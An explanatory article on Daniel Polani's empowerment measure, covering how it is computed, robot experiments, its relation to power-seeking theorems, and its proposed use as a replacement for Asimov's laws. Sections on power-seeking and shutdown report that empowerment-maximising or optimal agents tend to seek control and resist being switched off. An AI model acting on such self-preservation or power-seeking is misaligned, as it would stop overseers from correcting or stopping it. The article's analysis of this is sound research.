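# Daniel Polani's empowerment formalism and its use for safe, helpful agents

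## What empowerment measures and how it is computed

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's possible actions can influence what that agent later senses. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a program. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure at the University of Hertfordshire in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a goal that would make sense for any agent without a particular task, and summed it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed that robots should maintain the empowerment of the people around them. This proposal brought the measure from artificial life research into discussions of AI safety.

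Polani received his doctorate from the University of Mainz in 1996, worked at the University of Lübeck and moved to the University of Hertfordshire in 2002. He is now Professor of Artificial Intelligence there, leads the Adaptive Systems Research Group and directs the university's centre for AI and robotics research, according to ART-AI's seminar notice *Organisation of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop with Daniel Polani* (2025).

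Most of Polani's work starts from the idea that organisms need information much as they need food, and must use it efficiently. He uses "information" in Claude Shannon's 1948 sense, which measures how many alternatives a signal distinguishes, regardless of what the signal means. Sensing and thinking use energy, so a well-adapted organism should take in little more information than it needs to act well. For example, fish that live in permanent darkness tend to lose their eyes. *Information: Currency of Life?* (2009), an essay by Polani, discusses how such principles might join the known universals of biology, such as the genetic code and ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. On his University of Hertfordshire profile, he calls this research programme "information bookkeeping".

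### The loop as a communication channel

Empowerment is defined in terms of the perception–action loop, in which an agent senses something, acts, thereby changes the world, and senses again. An action can affect a later sensor reading only through the world. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv therefore treated the world as a communication channel with the agent at both ends. The agent sends a signal by choosing an action and receives one by reading its sensors some steps later.

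Shannon's theory has a standard way to rate such a channel. It begins with entropy, H, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty, on average, once another variable is known:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

If someone sets a light switch up or down with equal probability and a lamp always follows, the switch and lamp share 1 bit of mutual information. If the wire between them is broken, they share none. If the wire works but the person leaves the switch up 99% of the time, the mutual information falls to about 0.08 bits, because it depends on how often the person chooses each position as well as on the wiring.

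Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve, so it does not depend on how often the agent actually takes each action. A working on/off switch has a capacity of 1 bit, however rarely anyone uses it.

A second mistake is to treat correlation as influence. A cockerel's crow carries information about how light the sky will be in an hour, but making the bird crow at midnight does not bring up the sun. In 2008, Nihat Ay and Polani defined information flow to measure causal effect. To compute it, one sets the first variable by intervention, independently of everything else, and calculates how much information about that setting reaches the second. Empowerment uses the same intervened-on channel but takes the maximum over all probability distributions for the input (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

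Relevant information, another of Polani's ideas, concerns the other half of the loop, from sensors to actions. It is the minimum information an agent must take in to achieve a given level of success. A driver deciding only whether to stop or go needs at most one bit from a traffic light, and doesn't need to know the colour of the pole.

Such sums need care because information, unlike energy, is not additive, as Polani (2020) stressed in *Information and decision-making*. Two thermometers in one room provide hardly more information than one. Polani also proposed a measure of this overlap, known as redundancy, with Malte Harder and Salge.

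### The definition

For an agent in state s, empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, where n is called the horizon, S′ is what the agent senses after the last action, and p(a) is the probability of each possible sequence. In the usual version the sequences are open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all n actions before taking the first. Closed-loop versions let later actions depend on what the agent senses along the way, but they are harder to compute.

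Writing out the mutual information gives

E(s) = max over p(a) of [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

The first term measures the variety of outcomes, and the second measures the unpredictability that remains when the action is known. An agent in front of a screen of random static faces an enormous variety of images but has no empowerment over them, because knowing its action doesn't help predict the next image. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) informally describe empowerment as the logarithm of the "effective" number of successor states that the agent can bring about, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*.

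Because empowerment is calculated as a maximum, it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it does. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv suggested picturing an agent without its controller, as an "empty shell" of body, sensors and actuators. Empowerment is a property of that shell in its surroundings. Similarly, someone who owns a corkscrew has the option of opening a bottle with it, even if they never do. The probabilities p(a) that achieve the maximum are therefore used only in the calculation. An agent that seeks empowerment does not use them to choose its actions. It computes the empowerment of the states it could move to and heads for one where it is high.

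Empowerment measures only the influence that an agent can perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv showed this in 2005 with a box on an unbounded grid and a horizon of five steps. If the agent can push the box and sense its position, empowerment rises near the box from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though the agent moves the box just as much. Whoever applies the measure has to choose the sensors, and the choice can change which states score highest.

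An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its starting state. For example, suppose a lever moves a light left or right, and a switch reverses the directions half of the time. An agent that can see the switch has 1 bit of empowerment in either setting. If the agent can't see it, pushing and pulling the lever are both equally likely to move the light left or right, so its empowerment is zero. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that average empowerment is never lower with full knowledge of the state than with partial knowledge, and never lower with partial knowledge than with none.

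### A worked example

In a world without chance the second entropy term vanishes. The maximum then comes from making every reachable outcome equally likely, and empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Let an agent stand on a square grid with five actions: a step in one of four directions, or staying put. It senses its own position, and walking into a wall leaves it where it was. In a large empty room the values are these:

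| Starting cell | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 61 cells, 5.93 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 36 cells, 5.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 21 cells, 4.39 bits |

The 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 different cells, because some sequences, such as left-then-right and stay-then-stay, end in the same cell. Each additional bit of empowerment means twice as many possible outcomes, so at five steps an agent in the corner, with about 1.5 bits less than one on the open floor, can reach roughly a third as many cells.

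Whether empowerment differs between states depends on the horizon. With one step, an agent in the middle of a tiny cell block and an agent on an open plain both have 2.32 bits. With too many steps, the differences disappear again. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent in a ten-by-ten maze with a horizon of 100 can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is log2 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and gives no reason to prefer one cell to another. Extending the sensors has a similar effect. An agent that sensed a full record of its own past actions could tell every action sequence from every other, so it would have maximum empowerment in every state. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since all-knowing and all-powerful agents find no structure in the world to act on.

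Chance can reduce empowerment. Suppose an agent has two actions and two possible effects, and each action has its intended effect 90% of the time and the other effect otherwise. Using both actions equally often gives an outcome variety of 1 bit. Once the action is known, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the actions were fully reliable. It would be zero if each action had its intended effect only 50% of the time.

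If the controls were reversed 90% of the time, the figure would still be 0.53. Empowerment depends on how well actions determine outcomes, not on whether anyone wanted those outcomes.

Jung and colleagues computed empowerment for a larger noisy case, the "taxi" problem, a standard test in machine learning. A taxi on a five-by-five grid has six actions (four moves, pick up, drop off), and each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. There are 216 possible three-step action sequences. In the states they plotted, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats (units based on natural logarithms), or about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. This is equivalent to choosing among about five to sixteen outcomes.

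### Exact computation by iteration

When outcomes are noisy, there is usually no formula for the best distribution over action sequences, p(a). The standard way to find it is an iterative algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. The algorithm needs a table of p(s′ | a), the probability of each outcome for each action sequence from the current state.

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
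2. Average the outcomes over the sequences, using the current probabilities, to get the overall mix p(s′).
3. For each sequence a, compute d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log2 [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ], with the sum running over the outcomes. This is how far, in bits, the outcomes of a stand out from the mix.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
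5. Recompute the mix and the d values. Their average, weighted by the new probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment. Repeat from step 4 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose, for example, that two of three actions open the same door and the third opens another. With equal probabilities, the first door opens two times in three, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The duplicate actions have d = 0.58 and the third has d = 1.58, so reweighting multiplies their probabilities by 1.5 and 3. After rescaling, the duplicates have a probability of one quarter each, so together they are as likely as the third action, which has one half. Both doors are now equally likely, and the estimate rises to the correct value, 1 bit.

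The iteration converges on the true capacity as long as every sequence starts with a probability above zero, because the updates multiply probabilities and can't raise one from zero. But the table can become very large. Five actions over ten steps make almost 9.8 million sequences, although on the open grid they end in only 221 cells. Salge and colleagues describe one remedy, from work by Tom Anthony with Polani and Nehaniv, which keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from their end points. This makes long horizons practical to compute, but the result is approximate because a discarded sequence may have been the start of a valuable longer one.

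A cruder shortcut is to run a random batch of action sequences through a simulator and count the distinct end states. In a deterministic world, the logarithm of this count is never too high, but it is too low if the batch misses some states. If outcomes are partly random, the estimate can be far too high, because it also counts differences that the agent's actions didn't cause. For example, an agent watching a fair coin flip that it cannot affect would score 1 bit instead of zero.

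### Continuous worlds

Robots have positions and speeds that vary continuously, so the definition of empowerment needs some limit on precision. If an agent could set a real number exactly and read it back exactly, it could send itself unlimited information, and its empowerment would be infinite. In a simulator with finitely many actions and no noise, nearly every action sequence ends in a slightly different state, so every state gets the same maximal score. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to the simulated outcome, which one can interpret as the limited resolution of a real motor or sensor. The amount of noise is a modelling choice that affects the computed empowerment values.

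The simplest approach divides the continuous range into bins and applies the iteration above. Salge and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using an agent that can move by 0.2 along a line and whose positions are rounded to whole numbers. From 1.5 it can reach "1" or "2", while from 1.0 every move ends in "1". The agent therefore appears to have more options at 1.5, even though the line is the same everywhere. Finer bins reduce this error but introduce another. With few samples per bin, each action seems to have its own outcome, so the estimate approaches its maximum in every state.

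Jung and colleagues avoid bins by using Monte Carlo integration, which replaces an integral with an average over random samples. For each action sequence, they draw a number of outcomes from a model of the world. They then calculate how probable each outcome would have been under every other sequence, and use the results to compute the d values for the Blahut–Arimoto steps. They also let the agent learn the model from experience with Gaussian process regression, a technique that fits a curve to examples and estimates how uncertain the fit is. The method can handle strongly nonlinear dynamics, but it needs a model that gives probabilities, in their case Gaussian (bell-shaped) ones, and it has to compare every sample with every sequence. According to Salge and colleagues, all the applications in that work were too slow for a moving robot and had to run offline.

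The linear-Gaussian approximation is much faster. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes a current form of it. The method treats the action sequence as a small nudge to the path the system would follow if left alone, and keeps only the part of the response that is proportional to the nudge. It assumes that the actions have a Gaussian distribution and adds Gaussian noise to the sensor. It also caps the total power of the actions, roughly their average squared size, because unlimited power would again make the capacity infinite.

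The problem is now one that communication engineers solved long ago. A matrix maps nudges to sensor readings, and singular value decomposition splits it into channels that do not interfere. With noise of size one, a channel of gain g that receives power P carries ½ log2(1 + gP) bits. Water-filling distributes the power, starting with the strongest channel. Because returns diminish, the next unit of power eventually would add as many bits in the second channel, and from then on both receive some. Further channels join in the same way until the budget runs out.

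Changing the power cap can reverse the ranking of states. For example, at a power of 0.5, a state with one channel of gain 4 has 0.79 bits of empowerment and a state with two channels of gain 2 has 0.58. At a power of 4, the first has 2.04 bits and the second has 2.32. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in a simulated pendulum, where raising the cap created a new ridge of high empowerment around the position in which the pendulum hangs down. They add that a power budget suits radio transmitters better than robot arms, whose motors have hard upper and lower limits. The approximation also blurs sudden changes in what is possible, such as when a box comes within reach. The original measure is especially good at detecting these changes.

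None of these methods can start from raw camera images. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende of Google DeepMind made that step in 2015, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, and so brought empowerment into deep learning. They used the symmetry of mutual information: how much the actions tell about the outcome equals how much the outcome tells about the actions. So they trained a neural network q to look at the starting state and the end state and guess which actions came between. For any such network,

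I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(a | s, s′)

and the two sides are equal when q gives the true probabilities. Training raises the right-hand side by improving the guesses and, at the same time, by adjusting the distribution of actions. Nobody has to list all of the action sequences or write down p(s′ | a); samples are enough.

In the two-action example with 90% reliability, a network that assigns 90% probability to the more likely action gives a bound of 0.53 bits, which is the exact value. An untrained network that always assigns 50% to each action gives zero, and an overconfident one that assigns 99% gives 0.32 bits. Apart from sampling error, the bound cannot exceed the mutual information, but it can fall short by an unknown amount that may vary between states. This matters when an agent uses the scores to decide where to go, since a low score may reflect a lack of options or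 only a lack of training data from that state.

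## Agents that maximise their own empowerment, and power-seeking

An agent can maximise its empowerment with a greedy control rule. For each action it could take now, it predicts the next state and computes that state's empowerment. If an action could lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment, weighted by probability. It takes the action with the highest expected empowerment, then repeats the process from the new state. The rule is greedy because the agent plans only one step ahead, although each state's empowerment reflects everything the agent could do from there within the horizon.

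The maps that Klyubin and colleagues computed in 2005 show where this rule would lead. Empowerment rises near a box that the agent can push and see, so the agent would approach it. A fixed box only blocks paths, so five-step empowerment drops from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86 near it, and the agent would keep away. In a ten-by-ten maze, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). With ten steps, the highest-scoring cells were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, so an agent that looked only ten steps ahead would tend to find the centre of the whole maze. This works because the maze is similar throughout. Salge and colleagues point out that the world just beyond the horizon could be quite different without the agent having any way to know.

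### Balancing, games and building

In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues tested the rule on a standard problem from control theory, a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The agent can push the cart either way with a force of 10 newtons. Ten pushes take 0.6 seconds and allow 1,024 possible sequences, and empowerment measures how well these control the final angle of the pole. If the pole leans too far, no sequence can stop it falling and empowerment is zero. When the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest if it is upright. The greedy agent kept the pole balanced, although nobody had given it that task. Some leaning states, with the pole swinging back towards the vertical, had 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright resting state, but the agent could not reach them and stay there.

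Balancing happens to be what people usually want from a cart and pole. Klyubin and colleagues note that someone might instead want the pole to drop to the right, which an empowerment maximiser would not do. An upright pole is still a good starting point for either task, because the agent can easily let it fall but cannot raise it again. Jung and colleagues also used empowerment, without a reward, to balance a simulated pendulum and bicycle upright.

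Tom Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv applied the idea to two simplified games in 2014, a box-pushing puzzle based on Sokoban and a chase based on Pac-Man. The player could predict the effects of its moves but did not know the aim of the game. It grouped action sequences with similar futures into "strategies" and chose those that preserved its options. It did quite well in both games, which suit the method because mistakes are hard to undo. In the puzzle, for example, a player can push a box into a corner but cannot pull it out.

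The same measure can guide changes to the agent's body. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on a grid with a signal source and let an evolutionary algorithm arrange up to 20 detectors around it. The agent sensed only which detector received the strongest signal. The algorithm scored each arrangement by its four-step empowerment minus a small penalty per detector. Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters that located the source. From 12 cells on, they were thin arcs that indicated only its direction. When the algorithm instead evolved the agent's movements for a fixed sensor, many designs did equally well.

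In another experiment, a Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a desk, tilting its head at random and measuring the distance to whatever was in front of it. The researchers sometimes put a book there. They then searched for a one-bit memory that would maximise the robot's empowerment. Where the book made a real difference to empowerment, the best memories tended to recover most of that difference, and so recorded whether the book was there. The robot had only a record of its own actions and readings, with no label for the book.

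In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani placed agents in a three-dimensional block world inspired by Minecraft, where the agents rearranged the terrain to raise their own empowerment. Agents with different bodies produced different structures, because a change that gives one body more options may be useless to another.

### Why death needs no penalty

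Designers often have to penalise death to make a reward-driven agent avoid it. An empowerment maximiser needs no such penalty, because death reduces its empowerment to zero, the lowest possible value. Klyubin and colleagues explained in 2005 that once a predator has eaten the agent, all actions have the same effect. Only one outcome is then possible, and log2 1 is zero.

This aversion extends only to dangers the agent can foresee within its horizon, and the greedy rule trades risk against options. For example, an action with a 90% chance of reaching a state worth 6 bits and a 10% chance of death has an average score of 5.4 bits, so the agent would prefer it to a safe state worth 5. The score also doesn't distinguish death from complete helplessness, because a living agent that can no longer affect anything it senses has zero empowerment too.

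### Adding a task

Most useful agents have something to do, and the state with the most options is often not where the task is. In a method called goal-directed empowerment, the agent counts only options that serve its task well enough. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, define it as

max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), subject to: average of Q(s, a) ≥ a chosen threshold

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it carries out the action sequence a and then acts optimally for the task. A number μ sets the balance between empowerment and task reward. The Blahut–Arimoto iteration runs as before, except that it adds μ times Q to d(a) in the exponent, so sequences that serve the task become more probable. When μ is zero, the agent is an ordinary empowerment maximiser, and when μ is very large, it pursues only the task.

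On a nine-by-nine grid with somewhat unreliable movement, two-step empowerment averaged 1.93 bits before the agent had a goal. At μ = 128, empowerment fell to almost zero in most cells because few action sequences were still good enough. Another grid had a narrow tunnel on the shortest path to the goal. The agent stopped at the tunnel's entrance at μ = 0.03, stopped just inside at 0.04, and went through to the goal at 0.17.

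Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue that such caution helps when goals change unexpectedly. They tested this in 10,000 simulations by moving the goal to a random cell after five to eight steps. After the move, the agent that had taken a roomier route did no worse than one that had taken the shortest path, and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support because the comparison leaves out any reward the agent on the roomier route lost before the goal moved.

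Machine learning researchers have recently had agents practise gaining empowerment before giving them a task. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a grid world with empowerment as the reward, then trained them further to reach particular goals. To avoid choosing one horizon, they added up empowerment over many horizons, multiplying the weight by 0.95 for each extra step. They tested two simpler learning algorithms, REINFORCE and actor-critic, with 835 goal-training runs each. With these algorithms, agents that had practised learned from less data than agents that started from scratch. The practice gave no clear gain with PPO, a more advanced algorithm. All the experiments used grid worlds small enough to compute the empowerment of every state.

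### Causal entropic forces and active inference

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related principle in 2013. Their "causal entropic force" pushes a system towards states that leave a greater variety of future paths open. Unlike empowerment, it counts variety that comes from chance. Random gusts that could blow an agent anywhere would make its future paths more varied but would not add to its empowerment. Salge and colleagues call the principle a simpler "proto-empowerment" that might emerge from physics, though this depends on a law about entropy production that has not been proven.

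In active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, an agent has beliefs about the world and prefers some observations to others. It chooses actions that should bring the preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty. Friston and Polani co-wrote a paper with Wilson, Albarracin and others (2026, in *Active Inference*) that proposes empowerment as a measure of agency in AI systems.

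Their example is a small maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Both sides are traps it can't leave. At the start, left and right have the same expected result, so the agent effectively has two options, or 1 bit. After visiting the cue, it can choose among three distinct outcomes, or 1.585 bits. In a trap, it has zero bits. An active-inference agent that likes cheese visits the cue and then takes the cheese. A pure empowerment maximiser would visit the cue and stay there, since taking the cheese would reduce its empowerment to zero.

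Wilson and colleagues distinguish this potential empowerment from "actual" empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer in front of an open goal could send the ball anywhere, but wants to score and so has only one real option. The cheese-loving agent always has zero actual empowerment.

They conclude that physical constraints are the only effective control for agents with zero empowerment, and that as empowerment rises, governance must rely more on shaping an agent's preferences. The maze gives little support for this. The same agent scores 1, 1.585 or 0 bits depending on where it stands, so the score reflects its situation at least as much as the kind of agent it is. The paper acknowledges that in the standard software version of the maze, where the sensors report more detail, empowerment is already at its maximum at the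 start.

### Power as a means to other ends

Empowerment maximisers seek control because their designers make it their objective. A better-known worry in AI safety is that agents with other goals will seek it too. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival, because these help achieve almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

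They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the total reward that a perfect agent would expect to collect from state s onwards, with each further step counting for less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. POWER averages this over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

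The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can visit the second state but must return at once, its POWER is between these values, at about 0.59 for γ = 0.9. Empowerment is zero in the first case. Unlike POWER, it isn't reduced by having to return, and is 1 bit in both of the other cases at any horizon, because the agent can always choose which state it is in at the final step.

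Turner and colleagues then proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal agents tend to keep their options open. Here "tend to" means that if any reward function's rewards are reassigned to different states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the choice that leaves more options as favour the alternative. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so most of these functions favour avoiding it, at least for agents that maximise average reward over the long run.

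Gaining power can be a detour, so this result isn't true by definition. In one example, one route gives access to three final states and another leads more directly to two of them. The first route has the higher POWER (3/4, compared with 2/3), but the second is optimal for two thirds of random goals.

### The case against empowerment as a measure of power

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that POWER measures control over the future better than empowerment does. They first object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of horizon, made without regard to how much the agent values later rewards. Klyubin and colleagues had already called the horizon the main free variable of their model. For example, a predator that chases prey uses up energy and loses options in the short term, so only a long horizon would favour the hunt. But POWER also requires a choice of discount factor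 and set of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal were to reach a dead end, the dead end would have the most POWER.

Empowerment can alternate between odd and even horizons without ever converging. For example, an agent might start in a hall with four rooms, each with a single door back to the hall, and have to move at every step. After one or three steps it can be in any of the four rooms, so its empowerment is 2 bits. After two or four steps it is always back in the hall, so its empowerment is zero. A discounted sum like the one Schneider and colleagues used would remove this problem, because it combines all the horizons.

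The third objection is more serious, because it holds at every horizon. Turner and colleagues compare two small diagrams in which an agent passes through an intermediate state to a final one. A version with two states at each stage is enough to show the problem:

| | Fixed paths | Free paths |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | left or right | left or right |
| Second choice | none: left leads to final state 1, right to final state 2 | final state 1 or 2 from either side |
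| Empowerment, any horizon | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Possible paths | 2 | 4 |
| POWER at γ = 1/2, random rewards | about 0.62 | about 0.67 |

Suppose there is a reward on the left and another in final state 2. With free paths the agent can collect both, and with fixed paths it has to choose. Empowerment is the same in both cases because it depends only on where the agent can end up, and there are always two possible final states.

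Turner and colleagues concede that a different version of empowerment could fix this, perhaps one that measures the capacity from actions to the whole path of states instead of only the last state. That would give 1 bit for the fixed paths and 2 bits for the free ones. They still prefer POWER because it is built from optimal value, the usual measure of success in such problems. Measuring whole paths also has the drawback of counting two routes to the same place as different options, even if the difference is of no use to anyone.

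Philippe Capdepuy had already developed a version of this kind. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, set out his 2011 definition beside the original. It makes the agent closed-loop and replaces mutual information with directed information:

I(A → O) = sum over steps i of I(actions up to i; observation i | earlier observations)

Each term measures how much information the agent's actions so far add about the next observation, given the earlier observations. With fixed paths, the first step contributes 1 bit and the second contributes nothing, because the intermediate state determines the final one. With free paths, each step contributes 1 bit. Directed information therefore gives the same totals as counting paths. Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop empowerment to make little difference in most scenarios, although Capdepuy had found an example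 in which feedback increased empowerment.

Abel and colleagues extend directed information to arbitrary stretches of time and use it to define plasticity, which is how much an agent's observations can influence its actions. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment over it. The total information that passes between agent and environment is exactly the sum of the influence in each direction, and they prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity can therefore be in tension. An agent with no plasticity would not respond to anything it observed, including an instruction to stop.

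### Two different claims

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about agents with goals other than empowerment. They apply to perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds that the agents can observe completely, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The researchers say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, but they conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

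Control is an empowerment maximiser's objective, so no theorem is needed to show that it seeks control. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues wrote that someone who doesn't know what to do should "choose actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control". They meant this as a rule of thumb for when nothing else decides the choice, and they were mainly interested in how organisms survive. Catenacci Volpi and Polani also state that an agent maximising its empowerment aims to preserve itself.

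An agent with a goal other than empowerment gains options in order to use them, and may give them all up to reach that goal, like the agent that walks into the trap for the cheese. A pure empowerment maximiser has no other goal to use its options for, so it has no reason to give them up. However, it seeks only the control that it can perceive within its horizon. With a five-step horizon and a sensor for its own position, it would look for open floor and not seek money or influence.

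Whether an agent harms others by maximising its own empowerment depends on the situation. Capdepuy studied worlds in which several agents each do this. According to Salge and colleagues' summary of his results, in some worlds one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it, while in others all the agents end up with high empowerment even though each maximises only its own.

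## Empowerment in place of the Three Laws of Robotics

An agent that maximises only its own empowerment protects other people's options only by accident. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, therefore proposed that a robot should also compute the empowerment of the human it works with and act to keep it high. They presented this as an alternative to the best-known rules for robots, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published in 1942. In brief:

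1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless this would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this would break the First or Second Law.

Asimov later argued that the laws describe what people expect of any tool: it should be safe, do what its user wants and not break easily. In the university's announcement, *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017), Polani said that the group noticed the connection while trying out empowerment in more complex situations.

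A switch that stops the robot is a simpler safety measure, but stopping is not always safe. The University of Hertfordshire's *New ethical standards for robots* contrasts factory robots, which shut down when someone comes near, with care robots, which might need to catch an elderly person about to fall. Salge and Polani also wanted a guide that would let a robot set its own goals in situations nobody had planned for, and choose between equally effective ways of doing its job.

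### The case against rules in words

Salge and Polani object to Asimov's laws mainly because the laws are written in language. In 2017, robots could not act on an instruction such as "do no harm". A robot senses the world so differently from a person that even a common word like "harm" has no obvious counterpart in its sensor readings. The Second Law is even harder to follow, because the robot has to understand whatever order it is given. Perfect comprehension would not be enough, because people disagree about what the words mean. Lawyers argue about what counts as harm, and Americans have spent decades interpreting short constitutional amendments. In several of Asimov's own stories, robots find loopholes in the laws.

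The point about comprehension is dated, since language models now follow verbal instructions and can even steer simulated robots. But ambiguity and loopholes remain. "Harm" has several defensible readings, even for a model that can interpret it as well as a lawyer, and someone still has to decide which one the robot should act on.

### Three channels

Empowerment normally connects an agent's actions to its own later sensor readings, but the two ends of the channel can belong to different agents. Salge and Polani use three combinations:

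| Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors | Intended effect | Nearest law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | Robot's | Robot's | Self-preservation | Third |
| Human empowerment | Human's | Human's | Protection of the human | First |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | Human's | Robot's | Responsiveness to the human | Second, roughly |

In all three cases the robot chooses its actions to raise the quantity, even where the formula is about the human's actions. Polani briefly explained the approach for the public in *Empowering robots for ethical behavior* (2017). The group wanted the robot to "see the world through the eyes of the human", so keeping the human safe means acting to increase the human's empowerment.

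The simulations in the 2017 paper place a robot and a human on a flat floor. Each senses only its own position. Salge and Polani computed one of the three quantities for each position the robot could occupy and mapped the results. The maps show which positions a robot would prefer, and a greedy robot would move towards higher values.

### Robot empowerment, unpredictable people and shutdown

In one simulation, the robot shuts down whenever it is within a fixed distance of the human, so its empowerment inside that circle is zero. Its empowerment is also reduced just outside the circle, because the human might step towards it. To estimate this risk, Salge and Polani sampled 2,000 random three-step paths for the human. When they instead used a more accurate prediction, in which the human was heading for the upper left, the danger zone moved in that direction and the contrast between good and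 bad positions became sharper. A robot that can predict the human well can stay closer, provided it keeps out of the human's way.

An unpredictable person reduces the robot's empowerment even without a shutdown device, because the robot can no longer predict the results of its actions. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents heading towards each other, one of which steered to maximise its four-step empowerment. Most runs ended in a collision when the other agent moved in a straight line, as the first one's model predicted, but only three did when the other agent steered at random. The agents bounced off each other undamaged, so the first agent was avoiding uncertainty rather than the impact.

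A robot's ignorance lowers the empowerment it computes, just as real randomness does. A robot that is still learning how people behave may therefore avoid the encounters it needs to learn from. Salge and Polani suggest that such robots would need an organised process of socialisation, much as young animals do.

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016), Guckelsberger and Salge concluded that switching a robot off reduces its empowerment to zero, however full its battery is, because nothing it could do would restore its control. A robot that maintains its empowerment "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down". This counted in the measure's favour for them, because they were asking whether artificial agents could have something like a living organism's concern for its own existence, but it would be a defect in a care robot. Asimov's Third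 Law makes self-preservation give way to obedience, but robot empowerment alone does not.

Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013), a group that included Salge and Polani, applied robot empowerment to a wheeled robot they built to follow a human co-worker. From 950 recorded examples, its software learned how wheel speeds change the robot's position. The group computed the robot's empowerment across the test room in advance, and it was typically high in open space and low in corners and near obstacles. During operation, the software scaled up the values near the human so that the robot would follow, but set them to zero within one metre for safety. The robot drove around the obstacles to a spot that was as far from the human as the spot directly behind the person, but had more room to move. This shows that an empowerment map can improve a real robot's path. It doesn't test whether empowerment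 protects humans, because the group programmed the following and the safety distance directly and did not compute the human's empowerment.

### Human empowerment and the laser barrier

In another simulation, a laser beam blocks the human's way. The beam doesn't harm the robot, which can block it with its body. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam near the wall it comes from, because the human can then walk past. The robot needs no rule about lasers, only a model in which the beam limits where the human can go.

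The robot prefers this spot only when the human is close enough to the barrier to cross it within the horizon. Positions right beside the human score badly because the robot would be in the way. Farther away, all positions score the same because nothing the robot does there affects the human within the horizon. A robot on the far side of the room would therefore have no reason to come and help.

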